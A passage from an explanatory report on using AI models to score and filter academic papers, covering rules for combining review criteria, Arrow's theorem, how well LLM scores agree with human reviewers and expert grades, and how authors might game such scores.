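Organisers who write their own rule for combining criteria can get it badly wrong. *Loss Functions, Axioms, and Peer Review* (Noothigattu, Shah and Procaccia, 2018) describes an example from the 2013 AAAI conference, where the organisers wanted exciting but imperfect papers to beat safe ones. Reviewers scored eight criteria from 1 to 6, and a paper was supposed to get a strong accept if it had a 5 or 6 on at least one criterion and no 1 on any, but many reviewers ignored the instructions. Under this rule, a paper with a 5 for clarity and 2s for everything else qualified for a strong accept.

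Noothigattu and colleagues propose learning the rule from the reviews. Each review scores the criteria and gives an overall recommendation, so a computer can look for the function f that best maps criterion scores to recommendations across the whole community. They require only that f is monotonic, meaning that a paper with scores at least as high on every criterion can't get a lower recommendation. Weighted sums, caps and lowest-score rules all satisfy this. The organisers then apply f to the criterion scores in every review and use the results in place of the reviewers' own recommendations.

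The best fit depends on how one counts errors. Noothigattu and colleagues consider a family of measures with two settings, p and q:

loss = { Σᵢ [ Σₐ |yᵢₐ − f(xᵢₐ)|ᵖ ]^(q/p) }^(1/q)

Here xᵢₐ is the list of criterion scores that reviewer i gave paper a, and yᵢₐ is that reviewer's recommendation. A higher p gives more weight to large errors on individual papers, and a higher q gives more weight to reviewers whose recommendations f fits badly.

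There is no correct answer to test against, so they choose the settings by asking what a fair rule should do. If all reviewers recommend the same score for a paper, the rule should return that score. If one paper's recommendations, sorted from lowest to highest, are at least as good as another's at every position, the first paper should not score lower than the second. No reviewer should be able to move the rule's result closer to their own view by misreporting that view. They prove that only p = q = 1, which means adding up the absolute errors, meets all three conditions.

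The proof covers a simplified case in which everyone reviews every paper and agrees on the criterion scores. The learned recommendation for each paper is then the median of the reviewers' recommendations. Suppose five reviewers agree that a paper is very original and not very rigorous, and recommend 2, 3, 7, 8 and 8. The median is 7 and the mean is 5.6. If the reviewer who thinks the paper deserves a 3 reports a 1 instead, the mean falls to 5.2, closer to that reviewer's opinion, but the median stays at 7. Setting p and q to 2 would give the mean, which would reward the exaggeration.

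Noothigattu and colleagues applied the method to 9,197 reviews from the 2017 IJCAI, a large AI conference. The papers it selected overlapped by 79.2 per cent with those the conference had accepted. The researchers suggest that the change was arguably for the better, but the overlap shows only that the choice of rule affects about one accepted paper in five.

The method removes differences between reviewers and keeps whatever they have in common. If nearly all of them undervalue originality, the learned rule will too, so it does not protect against the kind of bias that worries Lee. *No Agreement Without Loss* (Barceló, Duarte and colleagues, 2022) reports that the organisers of AAAI 2022 used the framework. It also finds a trade-off between some of the fairness conditions and how well the method captures what most reviewers agree on.

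A rule fitted to human scores may also fail on scores from a model. GPT-4o gave nearly every ICLR paper similar, generous marks for soundness and contribution, so applying such a rule to its marks would result in recommendations to accept most of the papers. Designers would have to refit the rule to the model's scores, or correct those scores before applying the original rule.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

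Some philosophers doubt that a satisfactory combining rule exists. Kuhn argued that many ways of weighing the values of science are acceptable, but Samir Okasha (2011), in *Theory choice and social choice*, raised the possibility that none is. He compared a scientist choosing between theories to a society choosing between policies. Each criterion ranks the theories as a voter would rank policies, and the scientist has to combine the rankings.

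In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published his proof that voting rules face a general obstacle. Applied to papers, his theorem considers rules that use only the order in which each criterion ranks them, and asks for the following:

- the rule produces a consistent overall ranking whatever the separate rankings are;
- if every criterion ranks one paper above another, so does the overall ranking;
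- the overall order of two papers depends only on how the criteria rank those two;
- no single criterion always decides the result.

With three or more papers, no rule can do all of this. For example, suppose the organisers compare the three prize candidates two at a time and prefer the paper that wins on more criteria. The replication beats the new method on importance and rigour. The new method beats the flood model on importance and originality. The flood model beats the replication on originality and rigour. Each paper loses to another, so there is no winner.

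Okasha considers a solution from the economist Amartya Sen, which is to give the rule more information than rankings. The average in the prize example uses the size of each difference as well as its direction, so it can produce a consistent order. But it also treats one point of rigour as worth one point of originality. Doubling all the rigour scores doesn't change how the papers compare on rigour, but it makes the flood model win the prize. Somebody therefore has to establish how the scales compare, even when the scores are precise.

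Michael Morreau and Jacob Stegenga criticised the argument, and Okasha has replied to both. One objection is that the criteria can't rank theories in every possible way. The ranking of Copernicus's and Ptolemy's systems by simplicity is fixed, so a rule need not handle every combination of rankings. This objection is weaker for papers, because a conference with thousands of submissions will eventually produce almost any combination. Another objection is that the extra information Sen's solution requires may not exist for scientific values. That seems a serious worry for an evaluator whose designers have never said how much originality is worth a given amount of rigour.

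Heesen (2022), in *The Necessity of Commensuration Bias in Grant Peer Review*, applies the same theory to funding and concludes that proposal reviewers often can't avoid commensuration bias. The philosophical debate is still open. Boyer-Kassem (2026), in *Theory Choice with Ordinal Grading*, examines the choice between theories when the criteria give ordered grades.

For AI evaluators, the theorem is most relevant when a model compares papers in pairs on each criterion, because the results are then only rankings. An evaluator that gives numerical scores can escape it if the numbers are comparable. *Evaluating competing theories via a common language of qualitative verdicts* proposes a less demanding escape, in which all the criteria use the same set of verdicts. A good rubric could offer something close to this. The NeurIPS form already labels its ratings for quality, clarity, significance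 and originality with the same four words, from "poor" to "excellent". The shared words help only if the rubric's writers have decided that "poor" originality is as bad as "poor" quality. The replication's chance of a prize may depend on whether they have made that decision.

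## Testing whether AI scores measure quality

Organisers need to know whether they can trust an AI evaluator's score, whatever rule combines the criteria. Developers usually test the evaluator by comparing its scores with an outside standard, such as human ratings or acceptance decisions. The value of a good result depends on that standard and on what the developers want to claim.

### Stating the claim before testing it

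Michael Kane, an American specialist in educational testing, developed a method called argument-based validation, which *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review* (Qin, Jie and colleagues, 2026) applies to AI evaluators. Kane starts from the premise that testers can validate only a particular interpretation or use of a score, not the score in general. They write down the claim the score is meant to support and every inference between the evaluator's output and that claim, then look for evidence on each inference. If one inference fails, the score doesn't support the claim, however good the evidence for the others.

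Suppose organisers want to reject the single-run paper without human review because an evaluator gave it 4 out of 10 for rigour. They might argue as follows.

| Inference | What has to be true | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The evaluator applied the criteria as written | Check its reasons against the paper |
| Generalisation | Another run would also give about 4 | Score the same paper repeatedly |
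| Extrapolation | Papers with a 4 have weaker evidence than papers with a 7 | Compare scores with expert audits, replications or planted errors |
| Decision | Rejecting papers below 5 does more good than harm | Count the good papers lost and the reviewing hours saved |

Twenty consistent runs would support the second inference but not the third. Kane also separates evidence about what a score means from evidence that a decision based on it is wise. Even if the evaluator is right about the paper's rigour, the organisers could be wrong to reject it, for instance if the authors could have repeated the experiment within a week.

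A modest claim needs less evidence. If the organisers only want a list of papers that deserve a second look, a wrong score wastes some of their time. The scores also don't need to be on the same scale as human scores, as long as most of the weak papers end up near the bottom.

### What agreement with each reference would show

Developers have four main kinds of reference score to choose from.

| Reference | What close agreement would show | How an evaluator could agree for the wrong reason |
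|---|---|---|
| Human ratings | It can predict what reviewers will say | It shares their biases, such as a liking for fluent prose |
| Acceptance | It can predict the conference's decision | It has learned which topics are in fashion |
| Expert research assessment, such as the REF | It can predict how senior academics grade published work | It recognises the kind of work that strong departments do |
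| Planted errors | It notices faults of the kinds that the testers planted | It notices signs of editing |

Ratings and acceptance overlap a good deal because area chairs, the senior committee members who oversee each paper's reviewers, read the ratings before recommending a decision, so an evaluator that agrees with both has not passed two independent tests. Planted errors are the only reference in the table whose correct answer doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the paper, but they don't test whether an evaluator can judge the paper's importance.

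### How far human reviewers agree

*A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts and estimated the reliability of a single reviewer at 0.34 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.28 to 0.40). Roughly a third of the variation in ratings therefore came from differences between manuscripts on which reviewers agreed, and the rest came from the reviewers. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, averaged only 0.17.

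Even 0.34 may be too high. Larger studies tended to find lower reliability, possibly because small studies that found low reliability were less likely to be published. A simpler calculation, which gives the large studies more weight, gave 0.23.

Those studies concerned journals, and none appeared after 2008. Machine-learning conferences offer more direct evidence, because NeurIPS has twice sent the same papers to two committees. In 2014 the committees disagreed about whether to accept 43 of 166 papers, or 25.9 per cent. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues ran a larger experiment in 2021 as the conference's programme chairs, and described it in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023). They gave each of 882 papers two separate sets of reviewers and area chairs, who did not know about the experiment.

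One committee accepted 206 of the papers and the other accepted 195, with 99 in common. They disagreed on 203 papers, or 23.0 per cent, whereas committees deciding at random with the same acceptance rate would have disagreed on about 35.1 per cent. On average, each committee rejected 50.6 per cent of the papers the other accepted. The 23.0 per cent figure slightly understates the disagreement because it counts as agreements 118 papers that their authors withdrew after seeing the reviews. Without those papers, the figure is 203/764, or 26.6 per cent.

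The committees agreed least about the best papers. One committee recommended 29 papers for a talk or other special attention and the other recommended 25, but only three papers were on both lists. That agreement is 8 per cent better than chance, compared with 35 per cent for the decision to accept or reject. An evaluator that disagrees with a human committee about the best papers may therefore be no worse than a second human committee.

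Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who chaired the 2014 conference, used a simulation to look for the cause. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), they conclude that reviews are inconsistent because reviewers' assessments are subjective. If they are right, much of what statisticians call noise here is a difference of opinion, and some papers may have more than one reasonable rating.

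*The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) tries to estimate the noise without running another experiment, by fitting a statistical model to the public reviews of about 36,000 papers submitted to ICLR from 2017 to 2025. Differences between papers accounted for 38 to 58 per cent of the variation in scores, depending on the year. This is higher than the estimate from journals, but the scores were recorded after reviewers had read each other's comments, and the model treats any resulting agreement as a sign of the paper's quality. The model also underestimated disagreement on the NeurIPS 2021 papers that reached a decision, predicting 21.9 per cent when the real figure was 26.6 per cent. Huang describes the main estimates as exploratory.

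### The highest correlation to expect

Noise in the reference limits how well any evaluator can appear to do. The attenuation formula, which came up earlier with the two readings of "significance", gives the limit:

r_observed = r_true × √(rel_x × rel_y)

Here r_true is the correlation without random error, rel_x is the reliability of the evaluator's scores and rel_y is the reliability of the reference. For a single human reviewer, rel_y is 0.34. For the average of four reviewers, the Spearman–Brown formula gives

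4 × 0.34 / (1 + 3 × 0.34) ≈ 0.67

An ideal evaluator would never vary between runs and would measure exactly what the reviewers agree on, so rel_x and r_true would both be 1. Its scores would correlate at √0.34 ≈ 0.58 with one reviewer's scores and at √0.67 ≈ 0.82 with the average of four reviewers' scores. The table gives the correlations for evaluators with a lower r_true, still assuming no variation between runs.

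| True correlation | Observed, one reviewer | Observed, average of four |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| 0.8 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| 0.4 | 0.23 | 0.33 |

An observed correlation of 0.35 with single reviewers and one of 0.49 with averages of four could therefore come from the same evaluator.

The 2021 NeurIPS experiment offers a check on the calculation. Huang found that papers usually had four reviewers, so the calculation predicts a correlation of about 0.67 between the two committees' average scores. The actual correlation was 0.575 before discussion and 0.586 afterwards. These figures imply a reliability of about 0.26 for a single reviewer, which is between the two estimates from journals. At that reliability, an ideal evaluator would have reached a correlation of only about 0.76.

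The formula also gives a fairer benchmark than a correlation of 1. One extra human reviewer's ratings should correlate at √(0.34 × 0.67) ≈ 0.48 with the average of four others. An evaluator that reaches 0.5 correlates with the panel about as well as another person would, though possibly for different reasons.

Developers can't blame every poor result on noise, however. A correlation of 0.15 with the average of four reviewers becomes only 0.18 after correction. The formula also assumes that the evaluator's errors are independent of the reviewers' errors. If both overrate fluent papers, this shared error will raise the correlation between their scores, and the corrected figure will be too high. Even a correct r_true measures only the evaluator's agreement with what reviewers have in common.

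### Stricter instructions and the same ranking

Qin and colleagues tested how far instructions alone can improve agreement. They had the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 rate 7,083 papers from 1 to 10 under ten sets of instructions. The papers were submitted to ICLR in 2024, and each had three to five human reviews.

The simplest version contained only the paper and the review form. Later versions added reviewer guidelines, advice on conduct and ethics, and then the guidance for area chairs, with instructions to be selective and to choose the lower rating when undecided. The last in this series also included past score patterns and an instruction to form a rating and then usually subtract about one point, or up to two for noticeable weaknesses. The other versions used a slightly different form and varied the tone. The table shows six of the ten versions.

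| Instructions | Average gap from human mean | Standard deviation of the gaps | Mean absolute error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper and form only | 1.460 | 1.157 | 1.577 | 0.377 |
| With reviewer guidelines | 1.397 | 1.160 | 1.526 | 0.392 |
| With area chair guidance | 0.199 | 1.153 | 0.942 | 0.387 |
| With past scores and deductions | 0.052 | 1.183 | 0.961 | 0.321 |
| Critical tone | 0.748 | 1.146 | 1.115 | 0.403 |
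| Standard review | 1.330 | 1.127 | 1.464 | 0.423 |

Area chair guidance cut the average gap from 1.460 points to 0.199, but the rank correlation rose only from 0.377 to 0.387, and the standard deviation of the gaps hardly changed. Subtracting 1.26 from every rating made without the guidance would have produced almost the same improvement.

So the guidance improved the model's calibration, meaning how well its use of the scale matches the reviewers' use. It did very little for the model's ability to tell which papers reviewers would prefer. The version with deductions makes the difference even clearer, since it came closest to the human average and ranked the papers worst. (Two versions with similar correlations may still order the papers differently, if the gains on some papers cancel the losses on others.)

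Even the best mean absolute error, 0.942, is less impressive than it looks. For another part of the study, Qin and colleagues trained SciBERT, a small language model from 2019, to predict the human ratings from the text. Its mean absolute error was 0.790, and it explained 36.9 per cent of the variance. If its errors roughly follow a bell curve, a lazy scorer who gave every paper the human average would have a mean absolute error of about

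0.790 / √(1 − 0.369) ≈ 0.99

DeepSeek with area chair guidance was therefore only slightly closer to the reviewers' ratings than someone who had read none of the papers but knew their average rating.

SciBERT's predictions also had a rank correlation of 0.607 with the human ratings, well above DeepSeek's best result. SciBERT had the advantage of training on ratings of other papers at the same conference, and it may have learned which topics, methods and styles reviewers tend to reward. Hardly anyone would argue that SciBERT understands a proof, so a decent rank correlation isn't good evidence that an evaluator understands one.

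Noise in the human ratings explains only part of DeepSeek's shortfall. In the 12 largest research areas, the reliability of the average human rating ranged from 0.60 to 0.73, so an ideal evaluator's scores would have a correlation of about 0.77 to 0.85 with that average. Correcting DeepSeek's correlation of 0.423 for this noise raises it to between 0.50 and 0.55.

A single correction to the scale also wouldn't bring AI scores into line with human ratings in every field. The study adjusted the scores of four models, including GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to match the overall average and spread of the human ratings. All four still rated papers on the social and ethical aspects of AI too high and papers on learning theory 0.36 to 0.62 points too low, so a fixed pass mark would put learning theory papers at a disadvantage.

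The gap between model and human ratings was also 0.74 to 0.91 points larger for the third of papers with the longest titles than for the third with the shortest, after adjustment for other features of the papers. Title length may only reflect some other difference between the papers, and the reviewers could be wrong about the papers with long titles. Scoring the same papers with shorter titles would help show whether title length itself affects the models' ratings.

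### Scores and decisions at ICLR 2026

Some reviews at ICLR 2026 appear to have been written entirely by language models, so they could be compared with the others without a special experiment. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei et al., 2026) used all 75,800 reviews of the 19,490 papers under review. A detector had classified 21 per cent of the reviews as AI-generated.

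They compared how well the two kinds of score predicted acceptance, using the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen accepted paper scores higher than a randomly chosen rejected one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for perfect separation. On 8,015 papers with at least one human review and one AI review, the AUC was 0.822 for the average human score and 0.710 for the average AI score.

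This is reasonable evidence that the human scores were more useful to the conference, but the comparison favoured the human scores. Most of these papers probably had more human reviews than AI ones, and averaging more reviews removes more noise. Area chairs also saw the scores before deciding, and may have given less weight to reviews that seemed machine-written. On the other hand, the detector classifies text, so some of the "AI" scores may have been chosen by a person who let a model write the rest of the review.

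Baumann and colleagues also ran the AI reviewers from Agents4Science on 60 of the papers. Scores averaged 7.3 from GPT-5.1, 6.1 from Claude, and 4.3 from people. They report a correlation of 0.15 between AI and human scores and 0.49 between the AI systems' scores.

Both correlations probably come from these 60 papers, in which case neither is precise. The 95 per cent interval runs from about −0.11 to 0.39 for the first and from about 0.27 to 0.66 for the second. Agreement with people could therefore be absent or close to DeepSeek's on the 2024 papers. The models do seem to agree more with each other than with the reviewers, so a developer shouldn't treat a second model's agreement as independent confirmation. Their written reviews were also unusually alike. Claude used the phrase "how does the method handle" in reviewing 21.7 per cent of the papers.

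Georgantas (2026) reports a more favourable result in *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a test of a commercial system called AIPR. Georgantas founded the company and stands to gain from a good result, but published the hypotheses and success thresholds before matching any scores to decisions. The study also made a narrow claim, in which a low score was meant to flag papers that were weak by the conference's standards and deserved a second look. It did not claim to rank strong papers.

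AIPR scores a paper from 0 to 100 for novelty, rigour, applicability, clarity and citations, and takes a weighted average. Novelty and applicability each have a weight of 4, rigour 2, clarity 1 and citations 0.5. The test used 300 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. The conference had rejected 150, accepted 100 as posters and chosen 50 for talks.

With GPT-5.4-mini, AIPR had an AUC of 0.82 for acceptance and a rank correlation of 0.52 with the average human rating. With the larger GPT-5.4, on 100 of the papers, the AUC was 0.87 and the correlation was 0.60. The smaller model's results support the claim about weak papers. The conference rejected half the sample overall, but it rejected 90 per cent of the 59 papers in the lowest-scoring band and only 18 per cent of the 84 in the highest.

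The study also tested GPT-5.4 on the same papers with a prompt of about 50 words. Its AUC was 0.80, which is 0.07 below the full system's, with a confidence interval of −0.01 to 0.16 for the difference. A rubric of more than 2,000 words may have helped, but 100 papers are too few to tell. The short prompt was also less vague than it sounds, because it named the conference and defined a higher score as "more likely to deserve acceptance", a criterion close to the reference.

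Georgantas argues that the full system's main advantage is its reliability. In repeated runs on ten papers, its scores for the same paper had a median standard deviation of 0.7 points, compared with 2.8 for the short prompt. But the full system also gives different papers similar scores. If scores for different papers had a standard deviation of 4 points with the full system and 16 with the short prompt, noise would be the same share of the spread in both cases, and both would rank papers equally reliably. The study does not establish whether the full system ranks papers more reliably than the short prompt.

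Because the full system's scores were clustered, it accepted nearly every paper at a pass mark of 60. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on accepted and rejected papers) was 51.0 per cent, barely better than guessing, compared with 72.0 per cent for the short prompt. An organiser would have to set a pass mark from past scores before using the system to accept or reject papers.

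An independent study, *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026), found a similar pattern with other models. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 rated 100 rejected papers, 100 accepted as posters and 100 accepted for talks, all from ICLR 2026 and matched by topic. All three gave accepted papers higher ratings than rejected ones, but none rated the talks significantly higher than the posters. The median human rating rose from 4.0 for rejected papers to 5.33 for posters and 6.5 for talks.

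Human ratings distinguished the talks from the other papers better than the models did, partly because those ratings helped decide which papers became talks. At NeurIPS 2021, a second human committee also mostly failed to pick the same papers as the first. A fair test would compare the models with human reviewers who played no part in the decision.

### A department's average as the reference

Machine-learning papers dominate these tests because their reviews are public. The information scientist Mike Thelwall has run the largest tests in other subjects. *In which fields do ChatGPT 4o scores align better than citations* (Thelwall, 2025) used 107,212 journal articles that British universities had submitted to the REF in 2021, across all 34 of its subject areas. GPT-4o scored each article five times from its title and abstract, using instructions adapted from those for REF assessors, and Thelwall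 averaged the scores.

The REF destroys the grades of individual papers, so nobody could compare these scores directly with the experts' grades. As a proxy, Thelwall used the average grade of all the journal articles that the same department had submitted in that subject. If a department's articles averaged 2.9 stars, its best and worst articles both had a proxy grade of 2.9.

Using departmental averages as a proxy for individual grades lowers the correlation that even a perfect evaluator could reach. Suppose that individual grades in one subject correlate at 0.4 with departmental averages. An evaluator that reproduced every grade would also correlate at 0.4 with the averages, so one that reached 0.28 would achieve 70 per cent of the maximum. Thelwall, who had previously had private access to the individual grades, could calculate this maximum for each subject.

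That calculation only works if the evaluator has no separate way of distinguishing departments. In one subject, GPT-4o's result exceeded the calculated maximum, so the assumption must have failed there. Strong departments may specialise in topics that the model scores highly, whatever the quality of each article. An evaluator's scores could then agree closely with the proxy even if it could not identify the better of two articles from the same department.

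GPT-4o's scores correlated positively with the proxy in 33 of the 34 subjects, all except classics, which had few articles. Across all articles, the correlation was 0.420, compared with 0.223 for a citation measure adjusted for field and year. The model's scores also correlated more strongly with the proxy than early citation counts did in 26 subjects. Unlike citation measures, the model could also score articles too new to have been cited.

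The overall figure partly reflects differences between subjects. A follow-up, *Can smaller large language models evaluate research quality?* (Thelwall, 2025), gives GPT-4o's average correlation within subjects as 0.285. The study mainly tested Gemma-3-27b-it, a Google model small enough for a university to run on its own computers, which averaged 0.239. Chemistry articles had an average REF grade of 3.40 and theology articles 2.71, and Gemma also scored chemistry higher on average. Pooling the subjects would therefore raise Gemma's correlation even if it couldn't tell good chemistry from bad.

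Thelwall describes the model's scores as guesses, because no one can evaluate an article from its title and abstract. *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores* (Langfeldt, Aksnes and colleagues, 2026) later tested three models on 58 articles that an information science department had graded internally before choosing its REF submissions. Scores from GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash all correlated positively with the department's grades. None of the models clearly did better with the full text than with the title and abstract, although a moderate difference could have gone undetected with only 58 articles.

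If an evaluator agrees with experts equally well without seeing the experiments, its agreement can't depend much on having checked them, which matters for any claim about rigour. The single-run paper's abstract might report a gain of two points on three benchmarks, but it probably wouldn't mention that each benchmark was run only once. GPT-4o also criticised one article for leaving out details of its sample and coding methods that were in the full text.

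### Why the results differ

The studies report correlations from 0.15 to 0.60, but they asked different questions.

| Study | Papers | What the evaluator read | Reference | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues | 7,083 from one conference | Full text | Average of 3–5 ratings | 0.32 to 0.42 |
| Baumann and colleagues | Probably 60 from one conference | PDF | Human ratings | 0.15 |
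| Georgantas | 300 from one conference, chosen by decision | PDF | Average rating | 0.52, or 0.60 with a larger model on 100 papers |
| Thelwall | 107,212 published articles | Title and abstract | Department's average grade | 0.42 overall |

Part of the gap comes from how the researchers chose their papers. In the AIPR test, papers chosen for talks made up a third of the accepted papers, whereas at the conference itself they made up about 4 per cent. Adding exceptional papers spreads the ratings out and makes them easier to put in order. If the spread of human ratings grows by a factor u and the evaluator's accuracy stays the same, a correlation of r becomes

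r′ = u r / √(1 − r² + u² r²)

If the ratings were 15 per cent more spread out, DeepSeek's correlation of 0.42 would rise to about 0.47, and if they were 30 per cent more spread out, it would rise to about 0.52. The choice of papers could therefore explain some or all of the difference between DeepSeek and AIPR with the smaller model. AIPR also used newer models, which may be better at the task.

Published articles create the opposite problem. Every article in the REF sample had passed peer review, and its authors' university had picked it as some of their best work, so the articles probably differed less in quality. Averaging scores by department then hides many of the remaining differences. A correlation of 0.285 with those departmental averages might reflect closer agreement with the experts than the same correlation with the average of four conference reviewers would.

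For the same reason, the similar AUCs for AIPR (0.82) and human scores (0.822) don't show that the system predicts decisions as well as people do. The human figure comes from 8,015 papers that the researchers did not select by decision, and papers with talks were much rarer among them. A study comparing an evaluator with people has to score the same papers both ways, with the same number of scores per paper.

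### Papers with known errors

Testing an AI reviewer on errors planted in papers avoids the noise in human judgements. The full AAAI-26 system caught 64 per cent of these errors, or between about 61 and 67 per cent allowing for chance variation. It missed roughly one in three, which is too many for organisers to treat a clean review as proof that a paper is sound.

A detection rate also doesn't measure false alarms. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 submissions contain a serious error, and that an evaluator catches 64 of them but also reports a serious error in 20 per cent of the sound papers. It would flag 64 + 180 = 244 papers, of which 26 per cent would have a serious error. If it reported one in 2 per cent of the sound papers instead, 78 per cent of the flagged papers would have a serious error.

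False alarms seem common enough to matter. Human experts had not found 43 per cent of the failures that MechEvalAgent reported, although some of those were probably genuine. Baumann and colleagues also point out that respondents to the AAAI-26 survey judged the AI reviews more likely than human ones to contain technical errors.

Planted errors may also be easier to find than natural ones. A tester can change a sign in an equation, but can't as easily plant an unimportant question or a flaw that only a new experiment would reveal. Georgantas looked at weak papers that AIPR had scored too highly and found that reviewers had mostly objected to the value of the contribution, or to faults that AIPR couldn't detect because it can't run experiments or work through a proof again.

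An evaluator can also name an error in its review and leave its score unchanged. AAAI's system gave no scores, so its test couldn't cover this. A direct test would score each paper with and without the error and measure the drop:

drop = score of the original − score of the altered copy

The more scores vary from run to run, the more papers such a test needs. With the short prompt's standard deviation of 2.8 points, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of √2 × 2.8, or about 4. A 5-point drop on one paper could therefore easily be chance, but chance would be an unlikely explanation for an average drop of 5 points over 100 papers. With the full AIPR system, the standard deviation of the difference would be about 1 point, so a 5-point drop on a single paper would be strong evidence of a real effect.

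The testers would also need a second altered copy of each paper, with only harmless changes. For example, they could edit one copy of the single-run paper so that test questions leak into the training data, and reword the introduction in another. The rigour score should fall sharply for the copy with the leak and stay about the same for the reworded one. If it falls by 5 points for both, the evaluator has probably reacted to the editing itself.

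## Using AI quality scores to filter or reward research

A score that is accurate in testing can become less accurate once authors know that decisions depend on it. Scores from the earlier formula, 0.8 × support + 0.6 × fluency, had a correlation of 0.8 with how well the evidence supported the claims. Suppose a conference starts rejecting papers with low scores, and half the authors polish their prose until its fluency is two standard deviations higher, which raises their scores by 1.2. If their evidence is as good as the other authors', the variance of the scores rises from 1 to 1.36, and the correlation with support falls to 0.8/√1.36, or about 0.69, even though the evaluator and the evidence have not changed.

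This worry is realistic, because Baumann and colleagues found that stylistic rewriting raised AI reviewers' scores by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale. For comparison, the median human ratings of rejected papers and accepted posters at the same conference, ICLR 2026, differed by 1.33 points.

Rewriting a paper more clearly may justify a better score for clarity, but it shouldn't change the score for rigour, because rewording doesn't add training runs.

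### Two tasks and one measure

Authors can make a score misleading without any tricks, just by working harder on the things it counts. The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, introduced the problem with the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test results. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking and drill the basic skills in the test. (One teacher in South Carolina went further in 1989 and gave her pupils the answers.)

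In the model, an employer can measure some of a worker's tasks but not others. The worker can move effort freely between tasks, and will work up to some limit without extra pay. Suppose a research team is happy to spend ten weeks on a paper. It can spend its time running checks, which an AI evaluator counts, or thinking about whether the experiment answers the question, which the evaluator can't see. The paper's value is the weeks of checks multiplied by the weeks of thinking, so a paper with no thinking is worthless. If the team works T weeks, and T is more than ten, the extra work costs it (T − 10)²/2.

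| | No reward | Reward of 2 per week of checks |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks of checks | 5 | 12 |
| Weeks of thinking | 5 | 0 |
| Evaluator's score | 5 | 12 |
| Value of the paper | 25 | 0 |

Without a reward, the team has no reason to prefer either task and divides its time as the field would like. When the reward is added, a week of checks earns 2 and a week of thinking earns nothing, so the team only runs checks. It stops when the burden of another week equals the reward, at T − 10 = 2. This more than doubles the score but makes the paper worthless.

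Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that in cases like this the employer does best by paying a fixed wage, with no reward for the measured task. Measuring the checks more precisely wouldn't help, because the problem comes from the unmeasured task.

That result is extreme because the model treats a week of one task as a perfect substitute for a week of the other. They also give a more general formula, which for a worker who doesn't mind risk comes down to

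best reward = B₁ − s × B₂

Here B₁ is the value of a little more checking, B₂ is the value of a little more thinking, and s is how much thinking the team gives up for each extra unit of checking. If B₁ is 3, B₂ is 4 and s is 0.5, the best reward is 1, a third of what the checks are worth. If B₂ is 8 instead, the best reward is −1, so organisers should discourage the checks. But s can be negative, because a team that repeats its training runs and sees how much they vary may start to think harder about its claim. If s is −0.5 and B₂ is 4, the best reward is 5, more than the checks are worth by themselves.

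So the argument doesn't rule out rewarding rigour, but the right reward depends on s, which nobody seems to have measured for authors who face an AI evaluator. The example also assumes that a team would do its five weeks of checks without a reward, and the team behind the single-run paper plainly did not.

Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. A conference could pay a separate team to repeat training runs. Authors would then have less reason to cut back on thinking to make time for checks.

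### How alike AI reviews are

Human reviewers also reward some things and overlook others, but they don't all overlook the same things. To find out whether AI reviewers vary as much, Baumann and colleagues compared the human reviews of 60 ICLR 2026 papers with new ones from GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They converted the reviews into embeddings and calculated the cosine similarity between pairs.

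| Average similarity | Human reviews | AI reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews of the same paper | 0.811 | 0.882 |
| Reviews of different papers | 0.470 | 0.646 (GPT-5.1), 0.553 (Claude) |

Both models had the same prompt, which probably accounts for some of the similarity. The difference was much smaller among the 75,800 reviews that the conference received. Across different papers, fully AI-generated reviews had an average similarity of 0.486, against 0.467 for the others. If both sets of similarities follow bell curves with the same spread, a random pair of AI reviews would be more alike than a random pair of the others about 58 per cent of the time. The difference still appeared in all 21 of the conference's main subject areas, and some of the other reviews may have had AI help, which would make the measured difference smaller.

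Embeddings capture wording and subject matter better than opinions, so two reviews could sound alike but object to different things. When Baumann and colleagues compared only the sections on weaknesses and questions, the standardised differences grew, which is some evidence that the criticisms are alike too. Similar criticisms aren't always a fault, because two reviewers who both notice that the single-run paper has only one run per benchmark should agree.

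Averaging reviewers' scores can't remove errors the reviewers share. If four reviewers make independent errors with a variance of 1, the error in their average has a variance of 0.25. If the errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the variance is 0.5 + 0.5/4 = 0.625, and adding more reviewers can't bring it below 0.5.

Losing variety among reviewers also matters when nobody makes an error, because quality has several meanings and, as Kuhn argued, competent judges can weigh them differently. Suppose half of all engineering reviewers would accept the paper on the bridge sensor because it is useful, and half would reject it because its measurements were not repeated. If the inventors try three conferences, and one randomly chosen reviewer decides at each, the chance that at least one accepts is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5 per cent. If all three conferences use the same model with much the same prompt,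 the paper will probably get the same answer each time. If that answer is no, the conferences will also reject other useful papers whose measurements were not repeated.

Baumann and colleagues similarly argue that human biases are scattered across many people and partly cancel out, whereas one model's biases affect every paper it reads. The papers may also become more alike. The average similarity between their abstracts and introductions rose from 0.497 to 0.529 after rewriting.

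### Whether to wait for a reviewer that resists gaming

Baumann and colleagues conclude that today's AI systems should not write paper reviews. Before that changes, they say, a system must preserve the variety of expert feedback, and authors must not be able to raise its scores easily without improving the science. Even then, they argue, the community would have to decide who is accountable when a review goes wrong. They accept AI help with tasks whose results people can quickly verify, such as spotting invented references.

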